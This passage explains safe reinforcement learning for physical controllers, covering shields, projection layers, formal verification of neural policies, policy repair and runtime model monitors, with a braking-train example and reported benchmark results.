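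Shields can also greatly reduce a policy's return. *Adaptive Shielding* describes a train that must repeatedly carry goods up and down a hill of unknown slope. Without a shield, the train earned an average return of 8.3 but crashed about 111 times in 80,000 training steps, and it still crashed occasionally in testing. A fixed shield based on a worst-case slope prevented every crash but cut the return to 5.5. A shield that estimated the slope during driving also prevented every crash, with a return of 7.0.

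For an aircraft that must avoid an intruder, the corresponding returns were 6.7, 4.5 and 6.6. The more permissive shield barely reduced the return. Without a shield, the aircraft crashed 987 times in training and 25 times in testing.

A shield can block so many actions that training barely improves the policy. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for agents that must reach targets without colliding. Under the more conservative shield, the agents could hardly move, so trained policies did only slightly better than random ones. The more permissive shield also prevented all collisions, and the agents reached their targets far more often.

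These losses come from the envelope, and more training can't recover them. Mitsch makes the general point in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that shielding confines the search to options that engineers have designed and verified. For example, the train can never learn to coast under the two-action shield.

Several researchers have suggested penalizing the learner whenever the shield blocks an action, so that it learns to avoid unsafe actions by itself. When Fulton and colleagues tried this in FOSSIL, their system for learning from images, the penalty lowered overall performance and did not steer the system away from unsafe states.

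They don't explain the result. One possible reason is that good behaviour often lies at the edge of the allowed set. The train's fastest safe trip, for instance, is to accelerate until the guard forbids it and then brake. A learner can hardly find that edge without occasionally choosing a forbidden action, and penalising those choices teaches it to stay well short of the edge.

Mitsch also regards frequent intervention by a shield as undesirable, but proposes including in the reward the safety margin that each action leaves, which is more informative than a fixed penalty. At 20 m/s, accelerating for a second leaves the train a margin of 0.25 m if it starts 131 m before e, −5.75 m if it starts at 125 m, and −20.75 m if it starts at 110 m. A fixed penalty would be the same in the last two cases, whereas the margin also measures how serious the mistake is. Mitsch's paper outlines a framework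 and contains no measurements of its own. Mitsch also warns that the scaling of such a signal can considerably influence learning.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Picking an action from a list works well when there are only a few. But many machines accept any value within a range, which lets a shield change a forbidden action slightly instead of replacing it with an emergency manoeuvre.

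Suppose the train's acceleration can be anything between −2 and 1 m/s². At 20 m/s with 125 m left, its margin is 25 m. By the formula from the envelope, accelerating at rate a for one second uses (1 + a/2)(20 + a/2) metres of margin, which is less than 25 m if a is below about 0.47 m/s². If the learner outputs 1 m/s², the two-action shield brakes at 2 m/s², while a shield that changes the output to the nearest safe value lets the train accelerate at just under 0.47 m/s².

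This operation is called projection. If π(x) is the action that the network picks in state x, and K(x) is the set of safe actions there, the machine carries out

the u in K(x) that minimizes ‖u − π(x)‖²

Projection selects the safe action closest to the network's output, but that isn't always the best safe action. After accelerating at 0.47 m/s², the train has almost no margin left and must brake hard in the next cycle. A smoother approach might be better for the passengers. The network can learn to take such effects into account if the projection is part of it during training. When K(x) is convex, engineers can build the projection as a differentiable final layer, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the network's weights would change the action the machine carries out.

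Finding K(x) is the difficult part. For the train, it follows from the invariant, but finding an invariant for a machine with ten state variables is much harder. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid writing down an invariant. Their method, PS2-RL, begins with a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. For a quadrotor drone, this region consists of states near steady hovering.

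A backup policy then steers the drone into that region from elsewhere. A state is recoverable if the backup policy gets the drone from that state to the region within a fixed time without violating the safety property. The recoverable states form an invariant, because from any of them the drone can follow the backup policy to the region and stay there.

For the train, the region is the set of states in which it is stopped before e, and the backup policy is full braking. The train needs 10 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so if the time limit is at least 10 seconds, the recoverable states at that speed are exactly those with a positive margin.

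PS2-RL simulates the backup policy at every decision. From the simulation it derives linear inequalities for the actions that keep the drone recoverable, then projects the network's action onto the set that satisfies them. The backup policy can therefore be an unverified neural network. A poor backup policy leaves fewer states recoverable and gives the drone less freedom, but the guarantee still holds for the recoverable states.

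Training has two phases. The first trains the backup policy, which earns a reward of βᴺ (with β below 1) if it reaches the region safely after N steps and zero otherwise. This favours policies that recover quickly, which makes more states recoverable within the time limit. The second phase trains the task policy, with the projection as its last layer.

Yun and colleagues prove that the combined policy is safe whatever weights the task network has, provided the drone starts in a recoverable state. As with Justified Speculative Control, the quality of the training affects only performance.

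In their main test, the task is to fly a simulated quadrotor in a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m, centred 2 m above the ground. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, but the safety property sets a ceiling at 3 m, so the drone has to flatten the loop. They trained ten policies for each method and flew each policy 1,000 times. The errors below are averages over the policies, leaving out the best and worst quarters.

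| Method | How it handles the ceiling | Position error | Runs below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | projection | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | projection | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | switches to a recovery policy | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | adjusts the thrust only | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty | lower reward for violations | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
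| Small penalty | lower reward for violations | 1.00 m | 47.3% |

Replacing the hand-designed backup policy with a learned one more than halved the error. Yun and colleagues attribute this to a larger recoverable set. In a sample of task-relevant states, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% and the hand-designed one from 60%. Close to the ceiling, where the loop is hardest to fly, the figures were 69% and 36%. CBF-RL did worst of the fully safe methods because its safety condition could adjust the drone's thrust but not its rotation, which is crucial for flying a loop.

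The comparison with model predictive shielding suggests that projection also has an advantage over switching, but it doesn't isolate that advantage, because the two methods used different training procedures and the task policy for the switching shield trained without any shield. In a second test, which required a vehicle to stay in its lane, 2.2% of runs with the switching shield broke the rules. Yun and colleagues suspect that the shield switched back and forth too rapidly near the edge of the lane.

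The large-penalty method tracked the loop better than three of the four fully safe methods, and its worst violation was 4 mm. In the lane-keeping test, it had no violations, though its sideways error was about twice that of PS2-RL. On test results alone, it is surprisingly competitive, but 1,000 clean runs of one policy show with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 0.3% of runs.

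PS2-RL's guarantee requires a known, deterministic model of the drone, and all the tests took place in simulation. The method checks safety only at sampled moments, so guaranteeing safety between them depends on a sufficiently fast control rate. Training the task policy took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between decisions. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds, and every run remained safe.

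Yun and colleagues also separated the effects of projection in training and in flight, using the best of their ten quadrotor policies. They took a network trained without a safety layer and added the projection only for the flights. The quadrotor never broke through the ceiling, as the theorem guarantees, but the network trained with the projection had 41% to 45% smaller errors in position, speed and orientation.

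They then switched off the projection for the network that had trained with it. The drone exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, by an average of 0.49 m at its highest point, almost exactly as far as the full loop rises above the ceiling. Training had never required the network's own actions to keep the drone below 3 m, because the projection corrected every action before the drone carried it out.

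## Proving the trained network safe

A shielded network is safe only while its shield is running. The quadrotor, for example, flew through the ceiling without its projection. The alternative is to prove, before the trained network goes into service, that its own actions never lead to danger. The learned policy can then run unaltered, without a shield. But the proof has to account for the network's weights, which shielding does not require.

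Researchers have tried to prove trained networks safe in three ways. Open-loop verification analyzes the network alone and proves a relation between its inputs and outputs. Closed-loop verification follows the network and the system it controls together, step by step, for a limited time. Certificate methods train a second function and prove that it has properties that imply safety for all time.

### Bounding a network's output

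Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function, often the ReLU function max(0, x). Computing the output for one input is easy, but a proof has to cover every input in a region, such as every combination of position and speed that the train might have.

Linear bound propagation does this by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum x can be anything from −1 to 3. Its ReLU output then lies between 0 and 0.75(x + 1), the line that joins the two ends of the curve. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so a program can carry these bounds through the network layer by layer and end with two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output.

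The lines leave some slack. At x = 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.75, but the true output is 0. Over several layers the slack adds up, and the final bounds may be too wide to prove a property that the network has.

Branch and bound reduces the slack by dividing the problem into cases. If a neuron's input x is split into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, the ReLU function is a straight line in each case, and that neuron no longer causes any error. The verifier computes bounds for every case, sets aside those that satisfy the property and splits the rest. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an input that violates the property. With N neurons whose inputs could fall on either side of zero, there may be 2ᴺ cases.

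Even if a verifier fully answers a question about the network, the machine may still be unsafe. The verifier might prove that the train's network never requests more than 1 m/s², but this property doesn't account for the brakes or the distance to e.

### Following the machine step by step

Closed-loop verification analyzes the network together with the physics of the machine it controls. A tool takes a set of possible starting states, bounds the actions the network could output in them, and computes which states the machine could reach in one control cycle. It then repeats the process from the new set. Tools usually can't compute the exact set of reachable states, so they compute a larger set that contains it. If none of these larger sets includes a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the cycles computed.

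The excess can grow with every cycle. Suppose the train starts at between 18 and 20 m/s, and a network has learned to set its acceleration to a = −v/10 once a second, so the speed falls from v to 0.9v each cycle. A simple tool might first compute the range of accelerations, −2 to −1.8 m/s², and then add it to the range of speeds. The lowest new speed it gets is 18 − 2 = 16 m/s, and the highest is 20 − 1.8 = 18.2 m/s.

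| Time | Actual speeds (m/s) | Computed speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 to 20 | 18 to 20 |
| 1 s | 16.2 to 18 | 16 to 18.2 |
| 2 s | 14.6 to 16.2 | 14.2 to 16.6 |
| 10 s | 6.3 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 9.2 |

The tool combines the lowest speed with the hardest braking, but the network brakes hardest at the highest speed. So the computed range of speeds widens by 10% a second, while the actual range narrows by 10%.

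This train covers less than 190 m however long it runs, so if it starts 200 m before e, it never gets there. But the tool's upper bound on the distance travelled exceeds 200 m in the eighteenth second, so the tool can guarantee safety for only 17 seconds and then raises a false alarm.

A better tool would keep the acceleration as the expression −v/10 instead of a range. It could then simplify v − v/10 to 0.9v, and the error would disappear. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this idea to real networks, using linear bounds in place of exact expressions. Its tool, CLIPPER, puts all the steps of the network and the plant into one graph and carries linear bounds through the whole graph. Where the bounds are too wide, it can split the range of a neuron or state variable at any step. In two tests with equal numbers of cases, splitting at intermediate steps produced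 final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

CLIPPER was tested on the 2025 tasks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools that has a category for neural-network controllers. The required property doesn't hold in four of the twelve tasks. The table covers the other eight and includes CORA, the strongest of the five tools compared with CLIPPER.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | CLIPPER | CORA |
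|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Car reaching a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
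| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The networks are small, the time spans are short, and the sets of starting states can be tiny. The car, for instance, starts inside a square with sides of 0.05 units, about 10 units from its target. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the continuous motion with fixed time steps, following the organizers' guidance for discrete-time tools. The guarantees therefore apply only to the simplified equations at the sampled moments.

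The two navigation rows differ only in how the network was trained. The second network was trained adversarially, which makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. CLIPPER verified it 8 times faster than the standard network, and CORA verified it 36 times faster.

Tighter bounds extend the time covered but don't remove the limit. A cruise controller has to be safe on a trip of any length, and no finite number of steps covers that. The one way to remove the limit is to find a step where the computed set lies entirely inside the set from the step before. The machine can then never leave the earlier set, which is called an invariant. A set that widens at every step, like the train's, never meets this condition.

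### Training a certificate

Certificate methods aim for an invariant from the start. The usual certificate for safety is a barrier function h, which gives every state a number. It must be negative in every dangerous state. In every state where h is zero or positive, some available action must also satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 can therefore stay there forever. The condition concerns one moment at a time, so a verifier never has to follow a run and no error builds up.

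The train's margin is a barrier function, except in the borderline case where it is exactly zero. It is never positive at or beyond e, and it stays constant under full braking (ḣ = 0). For machines where nobody can derive such a formula, researchers train a neural network on sampled states to serve as h. They then have to prove that the network meets the conditions in all the states between the samples.

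That proof is difficult because ḣ depends on the network's gradient as well as its value. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bounds to the gradient. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split a triangle along its longest edge whenever the bounds are inconclusive.

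In tests on an ordinary desktop computer, a barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds to verify, while the general-purpose solver dReal needed 635 seconds for the same network. The largest network, with 512 hidden neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. Difficulty also depends on the benchmark. On the hardest one, another network with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and 3 million regions to verify.

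These proofs establish that a safe action exists in every state with h ≥ 0, but not that a particular policy picks one. The barrier function can be the basis for a shield, but to certify a policy, a verifier has to substitute the policy's action into the condition, which adds a second network to the calculation. The condition also assumes that the control can change at any moment, whereas the train's controller updates it once a second.

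A Lyapunov function is the corresponding certificate for reaching a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run, so the machine must settle at the target. A Lyapunov function trained on sampled states must also be checked at all the states between them.

### From an envelope to a test of the network

A verified control envelope already has an invariant, so nobody needs to train one. It also supplies the property that open-loop verification lacks. VerSAILLE, the method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses both. It turns the envelope into a specification for the network:

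in every state inside the invariant, the network's output satisfies the controller monitor

If the train may use any acceleration between −B and A, this means

margin > 0 → (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2) < margin

where a is the network's output for the current position and speed (leaving aside cycles in which the train stops). A shield would check this inequality in each state as the train gets there. VerSAILLE checks it for all states in advance, by asking a network verifier to find a state where the margin is positive and the inequality is false.

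If no such state exists, the envelope's unlimited-time guarantee also holds for the network. The proof is the same induction over control cycles as for a shielded learner, except that the network's own actions always satisfy the monitor, so the train doesn't need a shield to replace them. No step of the verification has to analyze the network's weights and the differential equations together.

To state the theorem in dL, the method represents the network as a hybrid program that computes exactly the same outputs. The conclusion then has the familiar form, with the network in place of the envelope:

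init → [(network; plant)*] safe

The specification covers the whole invariant, including states that the machine may never enter. The network that brakes at a tenth of the train's speed fails because, at 10 m/s with 27 m left, it brakes at only 1 m/s² and the train would run past e. A train that starts 200 m away at 20 m/s never enters that state, because it still has 105 m left when it has slowed to 10 m/s. To certify this network from the train's actual starting point, an engineer would need a narrower envelope and a separate proof.

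Networks are also unreliable outside the range of values they saw in training, so VerSAILLE lets the engineer restrict the variables to that range by adding a test to the plant. A run that leaves the range counts as abandoned, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens next.

The remaining obstacle is that the specification contains products and squares, joined by "and" and "or", whereas most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard layout. An algorithm called Mosaic encloses the nonlinear conditions between straight segments, divides the inputs into regions and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Some of the violations the verifier reports are artefacts of the straight segments, so Mosaic checks each one against the original nonlinear condition. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is a single linear function on a small enough region,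 so the check involves only the network's few inputs. For the aircraft networks below, simply rewriting the specification could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

The first test was a cruise controller much like Fulton and Platzer's. Its network had four layers of 64 neurons and made a decision at least every tenth of a second. The verifier found unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs, and simulated runs from those regions ended in crashes. The researchers then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, it was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 units, where an emergency brake can take over. Verifying the retrained network took about two minutes. The proof about the car's motion needed no changes, so only the network has to be checked again after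 each retraining.

The same paper reports tests of four closed-loop tools from the 2022 competition on this controller, each on 0.009% of the state space. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a single control cycle of a tenth of a second. General-purpose solvers, given VerSAILLE's specification and the whole network, ran out of time or memory or returned no answer.

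The second test used networks that other researchers had trained to advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft. Each network handles one previous advisory, has six layers of 45 neurons, and picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The envelope came from an earlier dL proof about the collision-avoidance system the US aviation authority was developing. The analysis covered an intruder in level flight between 6 and 40 seconds away.

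| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
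| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at that rate, which causes a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks marked safe gave advice that led to near-collisions.

Listing every unsafe region takes hours, but the first one turned up within 84 minutes in every case and sometimes within three minutes. Engineers can use the full list to see where to retrain the network or where a fallback has to take over.

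The third test is a good argument for verification over testing. A network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. But the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws each gust at random.

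The aircraft networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest the method had handled. However, the paper says the bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of networks that are actually safe for unlimited time, rather than network size.

### Training with the verifier

One response to that shortage is to use the verifier during training. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a policy until a verifier can prove it safe for one step, then for two steps, and so on. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how to change the weights to move the computed reachable set away from unsafe states. The training objective combines the usual reward with a penalty for reaching those states.

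Training a policy to be safe at step 20 can make it unsafe at step 5, so the method stores every region that came close to danger at an earlier step and keeps training on it. If no single policy can be verified for all starting states, the method saves one policy for the states where it has been verified and trains another for the rest.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two driving tasks and three drone tasks. It verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods, and the policies still earned high reward. The guarantee covers only a limited time, however, and applies to a neural network model of the real system. The policies also had no accidents in full-length test runs, which lasted well beyond the verified horizon, but those runs are ordinary test evidence and don't extend the guarantee.

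### Repairing a policy that fails

Retraining changes the policy everywhere, so fixing one fault can introduce another. Blocking the action just before an accident is usually too late to prevent it. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 130 m left before e, and the network accelerates for one second. The train now has 109.5 m left but needs 110.25 m to stop. It will pass e almost ten seconds later, and no decision in between can prevent that.

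*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method that works backwards from failures to find actions to change. It computes reachable sets forwards until one includes an unsafe state, then searches for a different action at the last step that would keep the machine safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence of two actions, then three, and so on. It records states from which no available action can prevent an accident, so it doesn't search them again. Once it has found safe alternatives for all the failures, it looks for one set of changes that fits them all, applies it and resumes the verification.

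The method requires a policy that divides the state space into box-shaped cells and uses the same action throughout each cell. Because the action in each cell is known exactly, the verifier has to enclose only the motion of the plant and needs no bounds on a neural network's output. A repair can change the action in one cell without affecting the others. Kresse and colleagues build such controllers from small lookup tables, which can still be trained by gradient descent.

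The method is proven to return only policies that are certified safe, and its search is proven to end, though it may end without finding a repair. If the method tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one exists that can be confirmed using its enlarged reachable sets.

For cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five trained policies in about 19 seconds each, using only a definition of a collision and one alternative action, full braking. The reachable sets stopped growing in every case, so the guarantee has no time limit. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original policies had lost reward by crashing.

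When the method was also given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the policy's actions. With the same information, repeated fine-tuning of the same kind of policy took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Another fine-tuning method, which was given only the definition of a collision, produced no policy that was safe in all test runs, even after 200,000 further training steps.

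Spacecraft docking is the more impressive result, because no entry in the 2025 competition could certify the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues certified three policies from a larger set of starting states, for the whole approach to docking, which takes more than 850 steps. One policy needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 cells even though it had passed 1,000 test runs without a violation. The worst was safe from only 76% of starting states, and changing 3,309 cells fixed it. Each took between 15 and 65 minutes.

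In a driving task, the original policy had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but its reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the policy then passed verification. Simulated runs almost never enter some of those cells. The changes there may prevent a rare accident, or they may only compensate for the verifier's overestimate of the reachable set. In the second case, some of the policy's learned behaviour was replaced only to pass verification.

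### Keeping later training within safe limits

Further training can make a repaired or verified network unsafe. To prevent this, *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far each weight may move. The method needs a list of the unsafe actions in every state. It then finds a range for each weight such that any network within these ranges picks a safe action in every state on the list. Later training can use any gradient-based algorithm, provided that it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

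The machine takes the action to which the network gives the highest probability. If a state has n safe actions and their combined probability exceeds n/(n + 1), the chosen action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(n + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. Bound propagation, applied to ranges of weights instead of ranges of inputs, checks that this condition holds for every network whose weights are within those ranges.

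In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, then learned a second lake with the holes in different places. Agents mastered the second lake under every training method. When they were tested on the first lake again, agents with unrestricted training were safe in only 10% of runs. A standard technique that penalizes changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt's performance on the new task dropped slightly.

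The guarantee applies only to the original task, so it doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the new holes on the second lake. The method also needs a finite list of states, and its bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which leaves less room for learning. For the train, the list of unsafe actions would have to come from the controller monitor. Listing only the actions that take the train past e within the next second would be too late, for the same reason as in ReachECO.

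### What verifiable policies give up

Several of these methods succeed partly because researchers chose a policy that the verifier could handle. In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, two older tools supported only 4 of the 12 tasks, mainly because they require ReLU networks. An engineer who depends on such a tool must choose a network it supports, even if another design would perform better.

Certifiable policies can perform almost as well as ordinary networks. In the docking task, the competition's own network earned a reward of 3.10, and the three certified policies from Kresse and colleagues earned between 2.99 and 3.07. The researchers also cite earlier work in which such controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on a simulated humanoid robot, but nobody has verified one on a machine that complex. Docking has only four state variables, yet the policy already has more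 than 330 million cells. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

The policies in this section have a few hundred neurons, whereas generative models that plan a robot's movements can have billions of parameters, too many for any method here to verify. Engineers can instead leave the planner unverified and let it only propose a path, which a small tracking controller steers the machine along. The proof covers this controller and a check that every path must pass. Bohrer and colleagues use a similar division for ground robots, proving how the robot follows waypoints but nothing about the software that picks them.

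For the train, the planner might propose a schedule of positions and speeds that ends in a stop. Suppose an engineer has proved that the tracking controller keeps the train within 2 m of any schedule that never requires braking harder than 1.5 m/s². The check then accepts a schedule only if its braking stays within this limit and its stopping point is more than 2 m before e. If the next proposal fails the check, the train completes the last accepted schedule and stops.

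The planner can be any size, but the tracking controller has to keep some braking power in reserve to correct its own errors. At 20 m/s, an accepted schedule must therefore start braking about 135 m before e, although the train can stop in 100 m.

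## What happens when the model does not match the machine

Every guarantee so far depends on a model of the machine, whether the proof covers a shield, a network or a tracking controller.

### What counts as an accurate model

Fulton and Platzer define accuracy as a condition on single control cycles. Write E(s, u) for the state that really follows when the controller takes action u in state s. The model is accurate if, for every state s and action u,

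ctrl allows u in s → plant allows the change from s, with u applied, to E(s, u)

The condition applies only to actions the controller is allowed to take. At 20 m/s with 105 m left, the train's envelope forbids acceleration, so the model could be quite wrong about the effect of accelerating there without affecting the proof.

The plant model also has to allow what happens, but it doesn't have to predict it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, apply the same idea to whole runs, where a real system fits a model if it reaches only states that the model can reach. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller that fills the tank at half the permitted rate fits the model. A controller that checks the level more often than the model requires also fits, but one that checks less often doesn't.

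A vague model can therefore be accurate. Suppose the train's model allows full braking to slow the train at any rate from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². This covers trains whose brakes deliver 1.6 or 2.2 m/s². The equation v′ = −2 covers neither train, although braking harder than the equation predicts would do no harm here.

A vaguer model makes the proof more conservative, because the proof must allow for the weakest brakes in the range. At 20 m/s, it must allow 133 m for the train to stop instead of 100 m. A model that allowed any motion would be accurate for every train, but no action could be proved safe in it.

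### A train with weaker brakes

Suppose the proof assumes B = 2 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 1.6. The train is moving at 20 m/s with 110 m left before e. According to the model, it needs 100 m to stop, so it has a margin of 10 m. In reality, it needs 20²/3.2 = 125 m, so it will stop 15 m past e even if it brakes fully now.

| Seconds of full braking | Speed in the model | Real speed | Distance left | Needed, according to the model | Really needed |
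|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 110 m | 100 m | 125 m |
| 1 | 18 m/s | 18.4 m/s | 90.8 m | 84.6 m | 105.8 m |
| 2 | 16 m/s | 16.8 m/s | 73.2 m | 70.6 m | 88.2 m |
| 3 | 14 m/s | 15.2 m/s | 57.2 m | 57.8 m | 72.2 m |

The last three columns use the real position, and the last two use the real speed.

The table also shows which step of the proof fails. In the model, full braking keeps the margin constant, but with the weaker brakes the train loses 0.2 m of margin for every metre it travels, so its 10 m margin is gone after 50 m. The invariant fails just before the third second, and the train passes e after about eight seconds, at 6.9 m/s.

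With 110 m left, the envelope permits only full braking, so a shielded learner and a verified network would both brake fully and both overshoot. The envelope can also permit an action that makes an overshoot unavoidable. With 131 m left at 20 m/s, it allows one more second of acceleration, after which the train is moving at 21 m/s with 110.5 m left and needs 137.8 m to stop. The correct guard for these brakes would have required 158.3 m before allowing that acceleration, instead of 130.75 m.

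### Checking the model during the journey

A model monitor can detect such errors by comparing each control cycle with the equations. Justified Speculative Control already uses one. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives it from the verified model, starting with this formula:

⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺ and t = t⁺)

The plain letters on the left of each equation start with the values measured at the beginning of a cycle, and p⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ are the values at its end. The formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from the first set of values to the second. This is the right condition to check, but the train's computer can't easily evaluate a formula that contains a loop, open choices and a differential equation.

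The theorem prover therefore simplifies the formula before the train leaves the depot. It replaces the loop with a single cycle, because if one cycle explains the change, so does the loop. It turns the choice between accelerating and braking into an "or", and the guard into a condition on the old state. It replaces the differential equation with its solution. That leaves two unknowns, the action and the length of the cycle, and the prover fills them in with a⁺ and t⁺. For braking, the result is

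a⁺ = −B and v⁺ = v − B·t⁺ and p⁺ = p + v·t⁺ − B·(t⁺)²/2 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and v ≥ 0 and v⁺ ≥ 0

These conditions depend on what the real train does, so the prover can't establish them in advance, and the computer checks them during the journey. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the check succeeds after every cycle, the safety property holds at the time of each check. Checking takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. The water tank's monitor contains 58 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

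A monitor that required measurements to match the model's equations exactly would keep triggering the fallback, because a real sensor might measure 18.003 m/s instead of 18. Engineers can avoid this by including limits on the expected measurement errors and disturbances in the model before they prove it safe. The monitor then checks whether errors and disturbances within those limits could explain the measurements.

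### When the alarm comes too late

Monitoring the safety property directly would be simpler, but that alarm goes off only after the train has passed e. Monitoring the invariant isn't enough either, because once it fails, the proof no longer guarantees that any action is safe. With one check per second, the train with weak brakes would fail the safety check after nine seconds, the invariant check after three, and the model monitor's check after one.

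Detecting the mismatch after one second is still too late. The monitor can tell that the brakes are weak because the predicted speed is 18 m/s and the sensors measure 18.4 m/s. But the train needs 105.8 m to stop and only 90.8 m remain. The fallback doesn't help because it is full braking, which the train is already doing.

The monitor can't give an earlier warning because no one can measure the brakes until they act. While the train accelerated from 131 m to 110.5 m, its motion matched the model exactly, so the monitor detected no mismatch.

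If there is enough track left, the same alarm can make the train stop before e. Suppose the train starts braking at 20 m/s with 135 m left before e. After one second, it is moving at 18.4 m/s with 115.8 m left, and the envelope would let it accelerate again. If it accelerated for a second and then braked, it would stop 20.7 m past e. If the alarm makes it keep braking, it stops 10 m short of e.

Justified Speculative Control would react badly here, because the failed check would leave the learner free to accelerate. ModelPlex switches to a fallback that is safe according to the model, and here the fallback happens to be the best action even though the model is wrong. If an obstacle were missing from the model, the fallback could be the wrong choice, because a failed check shows that the model is wrong but not how to respond.

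Mitsch and Platzer address late detection with a third kind of monitor, the prediction monitor. Before an action takes effect, it checks whether the invariant would still hold through the next cycle under any disturbance up to a chosen size. This check requires a limit on how far the machine can depart from the model, and they note that no safety guarantee is possible without one.

A prediction monitor helps most against temporary disturbances. A monitor that allowed for braking 0.4 m/s² weaker than modelled would still accept the first two seconds of braking from 110 m, because the invariant still holds after each. It would reject the third second, but by then nothing could stop the train in time. The check covers only the next cycle and then relies on the invariant, which assumes the brakes work as modelled. For a permanent fault, the safety proof itself has to account for the weaker brakes.

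In a simulation of the water tank, Mitsch and Platzer ran the controller every two seconds. After 12 seconds, an unmodelled inflow began to raise the level by an extra 0.05 units per second. The model monitor detected it at the next check, and the fallback drained the tank in time. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that this worked because the disturbance was small.

### Where the mismatches come from

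The weak brakes are an actuator fault, where a part of the machine doesn't carry out its command as modelled. The position errors that Fulton and Platzer injected into their cruise-control simulator also represent actuator faults.

A model can also leave out physics that affects every journey. The train's equations are for level track. On a 2% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking rate by about 0.2 m/s², so a train that brakes at 2 m/s² on level track needs 111 m instead of 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. The water tank's equation likewise leaves out the effect of the water level on the flow.

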